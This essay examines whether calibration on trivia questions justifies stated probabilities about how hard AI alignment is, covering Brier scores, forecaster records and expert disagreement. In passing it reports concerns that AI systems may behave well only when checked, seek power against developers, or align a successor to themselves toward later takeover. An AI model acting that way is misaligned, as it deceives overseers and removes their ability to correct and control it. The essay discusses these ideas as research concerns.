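# How far calibration on trivia questions supports probabilities about how hard AI alignment is

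## The argument from trivia to alignment

People who say there is a 70% chance that aligning advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is hard are often told that the number means nothing, because alignment either is hard or it isn't. One defence of the number is that people can also be 70% sure of the answer to a trivia question, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, even though that answer is fixed too. Nobody can answer the alignment question yet, but anyone can look up the answers to trivia questions, and psychologists have measured since the 1970s how well people's confidence in such answers matches how often they are right.

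The usual meaning of AI alignment, according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), is getting AI systems to act as people intend or in keeping with human values. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the systems must keep doing what people want as they become more capable. Alignment difficulty is how much it takes to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Nobody has established how difficult alignment is. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has written that the difficulty of building safe advanced AI could lie anywhere on a spectrum "from very easy to impossible". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes this remark in urging any centralised AGI project to make finding out the difficulty a central priority.

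### Grading a degree of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. A question such as "How many countries does the Nile cross?" has to be reworded as a proposition, such as "the Nile crosses at least ten countries", before anyone can have a credence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes this kind of probability from the support that evidence gives to a claim and from physical chances, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay. If someone is 80% sure that the Nile crosses at least ten countries, the 80% describes their confidence, not a tendency of the river.

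Calibration is how closely stated credences match the share of propositions at each credence that turn out to be true. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, explained the idea to some volunteers with two imaginary quiz-takers, Paul and Baruch. Each answers 100 two-choice questions and says how sure he is of each answer, from 0.5 (a guess) to 1.0 (certain).

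| Stated credence | Number of answers | Paul: right | Baruch: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

Both get 72 right, so they know the same amount. Paul is perfectly calibrated, since his share of right answers equals his stated credence in every row. Baruch is wrong on four of the twenty answers he calls certain, and he does somewhat better than chance on the ones he calls guesses.

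None of this can be seen until the questions resolve. A question resolves when it receives an answer that all parties accept, which in a quiz happens when somebody reads out the answer card. A scoring rule can then turn credences and outcomes into a grade. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each credence and the outcome (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if false) over the questions. Lower scores are better.

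Someone who gives ten answers at 80% and gets eight right is perfectly calibrated at that level. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, so the total is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6 and the mean Brier score is 0.16. By the same rule, Paul scores about 0.167 and Baruch about 0.209. Nearly all of that gap comes from the four answers that Baruch was certain of and got wrong, because each adds a full point to the total.

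Perfect calibration does not guarantee the best score. A second person could also get eight of the ten right while being certain of five answers, all of them correct, and giving 60% to the other five, of which three are correct. This person is perfectly calibrated too, but scores 0.12 instead of 0.16. The improvement comes from discrimination, or how well someone's credences separate true propositions from false ones. Saying 80% every time does not separate them at all. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Calibration* gives a starker example. One person is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 99% sure and right 90% of the time. Only the 60% person is calibrated, but the overconfident person has a much better Brier score, about 0.10 compared with 0.24.

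The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, if the report cannot affect the outcome, reporting one's true credence gives the best expected score. Write p for the true credence and r for the number the person reports. The expected Brier score is then

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability r, and (r − p)² is smallest when r = p. Someone whose true credence is 0.8 can expect a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for claiming certainty. Some rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome instead of its square, the same person would expect 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

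When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 200 general-knowledge questions to 71 people, they answered about 64% correctly but claimed, on average, to be about 74% sure. All but five were overconfident to some degree. A long explanation of calibration helped no more than a short set of instructions, which makes it unlikely that people simply misunderstand the scale. The cause is less clear. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) accepted overconfidence as one of two fairly stable findings in a field full of inconsistent results, and proposed a new theory of its cause.

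### From quiz errors to AI risk

In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander applied findings of this kind to AI. An online calculator let people enter their own probability that dangerous superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would exist within a century. Its lowest option was 0.01%, and some readers protested that they wanted one in a million. Alexander answered them with the quiz experiments. By his figures, people who say they are 99% sure of a true-or-false answer are wrong about 20% of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time, which is fifty thousand times too often. The first figure, at least, looks about right, since Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers were wrong on 16 to 19% of the answers they called certain.

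He then considered one-in-a-million confidence about AI, which means expecting one error in a million statements of the same kind. At 25 statements to the page, these would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with predictions about the next hundred years of technology, at most one of them false. Few people would trust themselves to write those books, and the volunteers' results on the trivia questions suggest they would be right not to.

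Alexander recognized that some one-in-a-million claims are safe. Anyone can say of each of a million lottery players that this one will not win, and be wrong at most once. That claim is safe because it rests on a model in which the number of tickets and the rules of the draw fix the odds. Nobody has a model like that for the arrival of superintelligence, and anyone who built one would still have to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Alexander mentions investment bankers who put the chance of their strategy missing its targets in a given year at one in 10^135. The financial crisis came the next year, and the strategy failed.

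He had another argument that does not depend on quiz results. If there is a 10% chance that evolution had done the hard part of brain design by the time it produced a rat, so that the rest is mostly scaling up, and a 10% chance that researchers reach the level of a rat this century, then the chance of human-level AI from this route alone is about one in a hundred. Anyone who says one in a million is therefore rejecting such possibilities with great confidence, perhaps without having thought of them.

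The quiz part of the argument is good against extreme probabilities such as one in a million, but it doesn't help in choosing between 5% and 50%. It applies as much to someone who is 99.9999% sure that alignment is impossible as to someone equally sure that it will be easy. Much also depends on what counts as "statements of the same kind". Alexander chose technological predictions, which have a bad record, and a critic could choose a different group.

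### The premises

Alexander needed people to be bad at quiz credences. The argument from trivia to alignment needs only that some quiz credences are better than others, and that there is a way of telling which. It goes like this:

1. The answer to a quiz question is settled before anyone asks it.
2. People have credences about such answers all the same, and it is possible to grade those credences against the truth.
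3. How hard it is to align advanced AI is also settled, and also unknown.
4. So credences about how hard it is are in order too.

Premise 1 is meant to answer the complaint that alignment "either is hard or it isn't", which assumes that a settled matter leaves no room for a probability between 0 and 1. That assumption would also rule out everyone's credences on trivia questions, including Paul's, since what the spleen filters was settled before he gave his answer. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives a simpler example, in which someone flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin has already landed, but "50% heads" still expresses the person's ignorance and their willingness to bet on heads at even odds. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an introduction for sceptics, makes the general point that a probability is about the person making the statement, not about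 the object.

Somebody always knows the answer to a quiz question, whereas nobody knows how hard alignment is. This is a real difference, but it doesn't prevent us from having a credence about alignment, just as we can have one about the coin even though nobody has looked at it.

Premise 2 combines two claims: that the credences make sense, and that other people can score them. In a quiz the two always go together, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse. But a credence can make sense even if nobody can score it. If a tossed coin rolls down a drain before anyone sees how it landed, a credence of 50% in heads still makes sense, though nobody will ever be able to check it against the result.

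The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and people who work on alignment often talk as if it were true. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* spreads its author's credence over several possible worlds. In one, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine. In a harder one it is comparable to the Apollo programme, and in the hardest to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. The author doubts the hardest case, keeps substantial probability on the hard worlds in general, and asks what the evidence so far has ruled out. This reasoning treats the difficulty of alignment as an unknown fact. It may not be that sort of fact, since it may depend in part on what people do, and the claim that alignment is hard has no definite truth value until somebody specifies the systems, methods, budget and standard of success.

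### Three conclusions

The phrase "in order" in the argument's last line is vague. People draw at least three conclusions from the comparison with trivia, and these need very different amounts of support. The *meaning claim* is that it makes sense to have a credence about a fact that is already settled but unknown. The *scoring claim* is that such a credence can be graded against the truth. The *trust claim* is that a good record on trivia questions is a reason to believe someone's probabilities about how hard alignment is.

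For the meaning claim, one clear case is enough, because the opponent says that no credence about a settled fact makes sense, and a single counterexample refutes that. The counterexample does not have to resemble alignment, so a credence about which side of a covered coin is facing up will do. This removes one objection to "70% that alignment is hard" but does not answer others, such as the objection that the sentence is too vague to be true or false.

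Much of Alexander's later essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* supports the meaning claim. He compares a fair coin, a coin with a suspected bias in an unknown direction, and an unspecified process whose two outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The right credence in heads is 50% in all three cases, although the person assigning it knows a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unspecified process. A credence gives the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. If that is right, "nobody knows enough about AI to give a number" is a poor objection to having a credence, though it may be an excellent reason not to rely on one.

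The scoring claim requires more, and how much more depends on the reading. On the weak reading, a credence only has to have a score, which follows from premise 3 as long as the proposition is definitely true or false. For example, a credence of 0.7 in "alignment is hard" has a squared error of 0.09 if the proposition is true and 0.49 if it is false. But a score that nobody can calculate doesn't help anyone decide whom to believe. On the stronger reading, someone must actually grade the credence. This requires the alignment question to resolve, and the answers to trivia questions can't resolve it.

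The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes this point about P(doom), the probability that AI wipes out humanity. (Alignment difficulty affects that probability but is a different quantity.) The essay accepts that such numbers are coherent as expressions of personal belief, so it does not dispute the meaning claim. It objects that no outcome could show a figure of 30% to be wrong, since both survival and catastrophe are consistent with it. That objection would also count against Paul's trivia probabilities, because no single answer can show his 75% to be wrong, and his calibration has to be tested on a hundred answers together. The essay also makes a much better argument, based on the lack of comparable questions.

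The trust claim requires a closer resemblance between trivia and alignment than the other claims do, because it is an inference from Paul's performance on one to his performance on the other. Whatever made him reliable about spleens and canals must also be at work when he turns to AI. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* offers a reason to think that something might carry over, since it describes calibration as the ability to translate a vague feeling into a number and recommends quiz-style exercises as practice for real judgements. Perhaps that ability is fairly general; studies of transfer between subjects bear on this directly. But the feeling must also contain some information about AI. A person who is 60% sure of everything and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and barely worth consulting, so even a complete transfer of calibration would not show that Paul knows anything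 about alignment.

In his later essay, Alexander describes Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time, and argues that numbers with such a record deserve to be called the chance of the event. For readers who object to that word, he suggests "shmrobability", which he then applies to his own 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100. His claim about meaning still holds for that 20%, but the record doesn't automatically support it, because Samotsvety earned that record, and on questions that resolved. Alexander does say that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars landings or impeachments. The Cosmos Institute goes much further, holding that superb calibration on elections is no evidence about the reliability of a number for an unprecedented event. That seems too strong. If a forecaster's certainties about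 elections kept turning out false, most people would take that as some reason to discount the same forecaster's certainty about AI.

Trivia questions and questions about alignment differ in how clearly they are posed, whether we ever learn the answer, how many questions there are, which other cases belong in the same group, and how far the answer depends on human choices. Any one of these differences might undermine the trust claim without affecting the meaning claim, so each needs testing against all three claims.

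## What the question "how hard is alignment?" asks

Anyone who writes a quiz question also has to write the answer, which means deciding what the question is about. Nobody has specified what would make "alignment is hard" true. Doing so would take at least five decisions, each of which can change the answer.

How hard alignment is depends on which AI systems the claim covers. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that grades difficulty by the techniques that would be enough, suggests that fairly simple training was plausibly sufficient for GPT-4, while a slightly more capable successor might need much stronger methods. The answer also depends on which methods count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, explains in *AGI ruin* that he means difficult with "the techniques we actually have". That could be true even if somebody invents a better technique next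 year. Budget and deadline matter too, because a project that is hopeless with a three-year deadline can be routine if it has thirty years.

People differ even more over the standard of success. Yudkowsky sets it very low, to stress how far he thinks we are from meeting even a low standard. He would accept a powerful AI that performs some task decisive for humanity's safety with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from technologies such as nuclear reactors. A system that performed Yudkowsky's task with a 40% chance of killing more than a billion people would meet his standard but fall far short of Russell's.

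The card also has to specify whether the first attempt must succeed. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that a problem of that size could still kill everyone, because engineers could learn from a broken steam engine but developers may not survive a misaligned superintelligence. A reader replied that needing to succeed on the first attempt just makes alignment harder than the steam engine. The essay treats the lack of a second chance as a separate danger, while the reader counts it as part of the difficulty, so they may not disagree about any fact.

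### Measures of difficulty

The comparison with the steam engine comes from a diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Its scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". Olah presented it informally, and the labels can be read in at least two ways. Alignment might take as much work as the thing named, or the same kind of work.

*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from March 2026, gives rough estimates of the work behind the labels on the diagram, which its author had AI models produce. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. P versus NP comes out at 6,000 to 60,000, based partly on an admittedly arbitrary guess at how much work remains. By this measure, P versus NP is about as hard as the steam engine, and Apollo is far harder than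 either, though the gap is partly an artefact because the Apollo figure covers all of rocketry and the steam figure covers only safety. The order on the diagram makes sense only if its upper end measures something other than work, which the essay takes to be the need for a new idea that money and staff cannot reliably produce.

The essay concludes that alignment is harder than steam-engine safety but probably less hard than Apollo or P versus NP. It also guesses that roughly 10,000 person-years have completed 10 to 20% of the work, which implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, near or above the top of its range for P versus NP. So the essay seems to rank alignment below Apollo because it needs less work, and below P versus NP because it needs less of a breakthrough. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also expects that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem, and recommends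 many layers of imperfect defences. That is a reason to reject the comparison to P versus NP, but it doesn't establish how much work the layers would take.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the range into three scenarios with clearer definitions. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. The document's examples of these techniques are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies much of the feedback by applying written principles. In the intermediate one, alignment takes substantial scientific and engineering effort but can be achieved. In the pessimistic one, alignment is essentially unsolvable. The card still needs a date, because "existing" means something different each year. If a technique invented in 2025 turns out to be enough, the optimistic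 scenario is false as of 2023 but true as of 2026.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* makes finer distinctions. At level 1, AI systems with no special training do the commonsense version of what people tell them. Human feedback is enough at level 2, but AI feedback has to supplement it at level 3. Levels 4 to 7 require AI help in supervising AI, then tools for reading a network's internal workings, and then experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain. At level 8 researchers need a theory in advance, at level 9 they need a replacement for deep learning, and at level 10 nothing works. The levels are ordered by which techniques supersede which, not necessarily by how hard the techniques are to develop. The author allows that interpretability research (level 6) may turn out to be much easier than getting AI-assisted supervision (level 4) to work.

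A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, comes closest to defining what would settle the question. It specifies the AI's architecture, the tasks the AI must perform to reduce the overall risk, and the training and feedback it receives. Given these, whether the system does those tasks as intended becomes "a matter of logical necessity". This claim is slightly too strong, since two training runs with different random starting values can produce different systems, but the question is at least definite.

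The scale still combines two quantities: how powerful an AI has to be to reduce the risk, and how much feedback it needs to perform a given task safely. Stephen McAleese suggested plotting them separately. The follow-up keeps them on one scale because people who think one is high usually think the other is too. But that is a correlation between opinions, and one quantity could in fact be high while the other is low.

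The alignment tax is the cost of an aligned system divided by the cost of an unaligned one. One version measures cost in time. It is the number of years humanity would need if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI) only once it was more than 95% confident that AGI was safe, divided by the number of years AGI will take as things stand. One outsider roughly estimates that researchers who dismiss the problem would put this ratio at about 1, that leading AI companies would put it at 1.1 to 1.5, and that many researchers at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, would give substantial credence to 2 or more. The groups did not supply these figures.

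The tax depends heavily on the deadline. If alignment always takes four extra years, the tax is 24/20 = 1.2 when AGI is twenty years away and 6/2 = 3 when it is two years away, although the research problem is the same. The tax also depends on how easily people can become confident that an AI is safe, so it is high if safe AI is easy to build but its safety is hard to confirm.

### Two imaginary worlds

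In one imaginary world, developers could build an unaligned AGI in ten years. Aligning it requires a new mathematical theory that only 500 people can work on. They need twenty years to develop the theory, and the remaining work is quick. The total is 500 × 20 = 10,000 person-years.

In another world, ordinary human feedback is enough to align an AGI, but only in enormous quantities. Building an unaligned AGI would again take ten years. About 320,000 people spend eleven years writing and checking feedback, mostly while engineers build the system, which totals about 3.5 million person-years.

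| Measure | World that needs a theory | World that needs endless feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | Less than steam-engine safety | About the same as Apollo |
| Ten-level scale | Level 8 | Level 2 |
| Alignment tax | 20/10 = 2 | 11/10 = 1.1 |
| Anthropic's scenarios | Intermediate | Optimistic |

In the first world, alignment is easy if measured by total work but hard if measured by the ten-level scale or the alignment tax. In the second world, the reverse is true. Even someone who knew everything about both worlds would need to know which meaning of "hard" was intended before saying where alignment was harder.

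### Carlsmith's premise

Real forecasters have had the same trouble. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls one of them "Alignment Difficulty" and restates it as the claim that building aligned AI will be much harder than building misaligned AI that is still superficially attractive to deploy. Because this premise compares two difficulties, it would be false even if alignment took as much work as the Apollo programme, so long as making a misaligned system that anyone wanted to use took just as much.

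Carlsmith's idea of alignment changed while he was writing his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In the discussion of the report, he says he had implicitly thought of the problem as giving AI systems objectives that people would be happy to see pursued with almost any level of capability. He came to stress a weaker requirement, that the systems should not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs they actually receive. Developers might meet this requirement partly by limiting what a system can do or how far ahead it plans.

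Carlsmith gave the premise 40%. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave 95% to the corresponding step in a shorter version of the argument. Soares warned that some of the disagreement might come from his own concept of dangerous AI, which leaves out, for example, systems that are more like an extension of a human's will than an alien mind. Carlsmith objected that he wanted to leave open whether the systems in question would be aligned. Leaving out the most human-like systems could indeed make the remaining ones harder to align by definition. But Soares mainly wanted to exclude brain emulations and genetically enhanced people, and he expected the different definitions to cause little trouble, so most of the gap between 40% and 95% is probably a real disagreement.

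Superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions that have resolved, also reviewed the argument. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that they gave the difficulty premise 58%, well above Carlsmith's figure, but put the overall risk at 1%, compared with his 5%. They thought it much less likely than he did that AI failures would grow until humanity lost control. Using the overall risk to measure alignment difficulty would suggest that the superforecasters thought alignment was easier than Carlsmith did, when they actually thought it was harder.

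One of these forecasters gave two answers, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness", a term in Carlsmith's description of the AI systems. Carlsmith recorded the average, which is reasonable for a spreadsheet but isn't anyone's credence in the proposition under either definition. The *Alignment report reviewer questions* acknowledged that some of the claims were "imprecisely operationalized" and asked only for a loose sense of how likely reviewers found them.

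### What the experts disagree about

In late 2025 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considered then-current models pretty well aligned. On his reading of Olah's diagram, alignment is no harder than the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He worried about later systems, whose work people cannot check and which may learn to behave well only where someone can.

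Hubinger attached numbers to narrower claims. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining (learning to predict text) would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. He gave 10–15% to further training accidentally selecting a misaligned persona, and 20–25% to training on long-term, real-world tasks producing agents that seek power. Together these imply a 20–50% chance of at least one such catastrophe, depending on how much the three risks overlap. By late 2025 he had lowered the first estimate to 1–5% because larger models had not shown the problem. He could revise it because the claim was specific enough for evidence to count against it.

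Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had recently worked on AI safety at the research group FAR.AI, was much more optimistic in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*. He argued that AI systems were already learning to do what their developers intend, and that existing tools would probably be enough. On his page for the MATS research programme, he limits the claim that alignment is solved to "models in the current paradigm" and says that future models still carry some risk. This is compatible with much of what Hubinger wrote, and in their exchange Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working.

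They do give different answers to the same question about what happens next, which is whether supervision can keep pace with capability. Garriga-Alonso expects each aligned model to help supervise a slightly more capable successor, and thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it. Hubinger replied that smooth progress can still be exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. He added that a misaligned model wouldn't need to be able to take over the world itself, because if it helped design its successor, it could align the successor to itself and leave the takeover to later models.

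Hubinger's exchange with Yudkowsky is harder to interpret. Hubinger had said it was a close call whether he would prefer the "extrapolated volition" of Claude 3 Opus or that of a median human, meaning roughly what each would want after knowing more and thinking longer. Yudkowsky answered that Claude had covered no more than a millionth of the distance to matching a human in this respect. Hubinger then asked how the extrapolation worked, and whether it counted if Claude simply deferred to humans. Another commenter objected that, by that standard, a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would also do well. Hubinger agreed that it would. He and Yudkowsky may still disagree widely about Claude, but they were not answering the same well-defined question.

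Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is optimistic even though he accepts in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that aligning superintelligence "might end up being extremely difficult". He thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He considers this much easier because human researchers can read and understand the work. Hubinger calls handing research over to AI a very good plan, but expects the hard parts still to need a lot of human work. So both could give a high credence to "aligning superintelligence is extremely difficult" and still disagree about whether people have to do it themselves.

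Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He assumed no further progress on alignment, so the change suggests that he finds the problem less daunting than he did. But 5–8% is his probability of extinction, not his probability that alignment is hard.

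### Better wording

A defender of the trivia comparison can reply that quiz questions are sometimes ambiguous too, and that this doesn't make probabilities about their answers meaningless. For example, "The Nile crosses at least ten countries" is true of the river's basin, which spans eleven, but false of the river itself. A quizmaster can fix this by adding a word or two.

The question about alignment can be made precise in the same way, though it takes more words. For example, a forecaster could give a probability for this proposition: "By the end of 2035, no developer that uses only techniques published before 2027, and spends at most a fifth of its training budget on safety, will build an AI that can do a year's alignment research unaided without once acting to gain power against the developer's wishes." The proposition is clear enough for most purposes, although how anyone would find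 out whether it is true is a separate problem. The deadline and the budget are arbitrary, but a forecaster can answer the question again with different ones.

This works less well when the new wording changes the subject. *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* is a tiny play-money prediction market on which of Anthropic's three scenarios the company will endorse before 2030. At one point traders gave 56% to the intermediate scenario, 11% to the optimistic one, 4% to the pessimistic one and 29% to no endorsement. The market will resolve, but the result will depend on what Anthropic says, and the company might be mistaken about alignment or have reasons to keep quiet.

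The meaning claim still holds, because a person can have a credence in the long proposition about 2035, just as in one about the Nile's basin. But not every "70% that alignment is hard" expresses a credence in a definite proposition. A speaker with no particular reading in mind uses the number to express little more than a degree of worry.

This ambiguity is a bigger problem for the scoring claim. Suppose Ann and Ben are both 90% sure that today's techniques will not be enough for superintelligence, and both 30% sure that nobody will build a trustworthy AI researcher by 2035. Asked whether alignment is hard, Ann thinks of the first proposition and says 90%, while Ben thinks of the second and says 30%. Their answers differ by 60 points even though they agree on both propositions. If the first proposition turns out true and the second false, Ann's 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 on her reading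 and 0.81 on Ben's. Careful wording removes this problem, as long as they agree on it before they know the outcome.

It supports the trust claim less. Someone else has already made the questions in a calibration quiz precise, so people's scores measure how well they judge well-defined propositions. Anyone who gives a probability for alignment difficulty must first define the proposition and then keep to that definition while weighing the evidence. Carlsmith, a careful philosopher, found that he had been using a stricter idea of alignment than his argument needed, and he could not have learned this from a good record on trivia questions.

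## When an answer would arrive, if it does

The proposition about 2035 is clear enough to be true or false, but it may be hard to tell which. If a company announced in 2034 that its AI had done a year's alignment research without once acting to gain power, sceptics would ask how the company knew. Trivia questions don't have this problem, because their answers are known before anyone is asked.

### Four ways to fall short of a quiz

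A trivia quiz provides a hundred answers within minutes, everyone accepts the answer key, and the players are still there to add up their scores. Any of these conditions may be missing for alignment.

The answer may come only once. Paul needed a hundred answers to show his calibration, but the first attempt to align a superintelligence is a single event, so it gives each forecaster only one squared error.

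The answer may also come too late. A government deciding in 2027 whether to restrict the training of new models needs to know then whose probability to trust, and a score calculated in 2050 would not help it.

People may dispute the evidence when it comes. Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso agreed about the models of late 2025 but drew opposite conclusions about later ones.

There may be nobody left to record the answer. Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that nobody could discover in their own past a catastrophe that permanently wiped out life on Earth. Suppose a hundred planets are about to build superintelligence, each with a 30% chance of extinction, and each has a careful forecaster who says 30% and a complacent one who says 1%. Over all hundred planets, the careful forecasters average a Brier score of about 0.21 and the complacent ones about 0.29, where lower is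 better. But only the seventy or so surviving planets have anyone to compute scores, and on all of them the careful forecaster gets 0.09 and the complacent one 0.0001. The Brier score is no longer a proper scoring rule when one of the outcomes leaves nobody to compute it, because a forecaster who cared only about the score would report zero.

The survivors can still treat their survival as evidence about the risk, since it is about 1.4 times as likely if the risk was 1% as if it was 30%. Several writers have claimed that risk estimates based on the historical record are biased because no one survives to observe fatal histories, but Thomas argues against them. The problem in the example is the forecasters' incentives. It arises only for the very worst outcomes, because people would still be around to record a lesser failure, such as a misaligned system stealing some money and getting caught.

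### Failure is easier to see than success

A disaster could end the argument about how hard alignment is. If several developers carefully applied the best known methods and their systems seized power anyway, few survivors, if there were any, would still call alignment easy. A single disaster would be less conclusive, because the developer might have skipped precautions that would have worked.

No amount of good behaviour can prove that a system will never act against its developer's wishes, though a single failure would disprove it. Testing can at least put an upper limit on the likely failure rate. A system that fails on one occasion in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing a thousand independent tests, so a clean result is some evidence against a failure rate that high. A system that fails once in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing the same tests. Anyone who wants to be 95% sure that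 the rate is below one in a million needs about three million clean tests, and the tests have to resemble the situations the system will meet in use.

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. If a system behaves well only where someone can check, more checks of the same kind won't reveal that. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in December, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Even if a system really is well behaved, we still won't know whether the next one will be, or whether this one was easy to align or its developers worked extremely hard.

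After fifty years with superintelligent systems and no disaster, most people would probably consider the question settled, even without certainty. But fifty years is a long wait, and a few stubborn pessimists would be enough to prevent full agreement.

### Facts that took a long time to come out

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, left mathematicians with a similar imbalance for 167 years. It is usually stated as the claim that infinitely many zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. A single zero off the line would have refuted it, while the trillions that computers had found on the line proved nothing about the rest. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Bernhard Riemann's 1859 opinion that the claim was "very probable". Riemann had briefly tried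 to prove it, then put the search aside because he didn't need a proof for what he was doing.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had obtained with Anthropic's models. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code's final theorem matched the vetted statement. Several separate programs had checked the proof itself, including two that have been proved never to accept a false proof.

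The checks on the statement matter as much as the checks on the proof. A month earlier, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) had warned in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Lean might verify a theorem other than the one people intended. This is the same problem of wording, which somebody had dealt with in advance in this case.

Riemann's opinion that his hypothesis was "very probable" can now be scored. If he meant a probability of 0.9, his Brier score is 0.01. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to understand the proof, but nobody needs to understand why the hypothesis is true to score a probability assigned to it.

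Other experts have done worse on a question about matrix multiplication. Multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, and since the late 1960s computer scientists have wanted to know how small ω can be. The schoolbook method gives 3, and Volker Strassen found a method that gives about 2.81. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that over the decades he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the true value was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Anyone who was 95% sure of 2 gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. Aaronson had been sceptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had no argument for a higher value. The proof lets us roughly grade a whole field, decades late, but the grade rests on one man's memory of what his colleagues said. If they had written down their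 probabilities, other people could now score each of them.

The question need not be mathematical. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, which computers use to sign messages. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that each curve came from a "seed", a string of 20 bytes that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Most researchers trusted the curves, but some people suspected that the NSA had chosen seeds whose curves only it could break. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke about him and a colleague deserving a raise. Solinas had forgotten the exact words, and he died in 2023.

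In October 2026 a team at Anthropic found that the story was wrong and that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds, which are 20-byte strings that nobody could plausibly match by luck (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

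The discovery also bears on the suspicion. Two critics had described a way to plant a weakness that needed 70 bits of freedom, or about 10^21 seeds to choose from. Even if the NSA could pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first sixteen suitable seeds that each one produced, it had only about a billion choices. Valsorda concludes that this rules out the technique completely. It is still unexplained why roughly half of the seeds that pass all the known tests never appeared in the standard.

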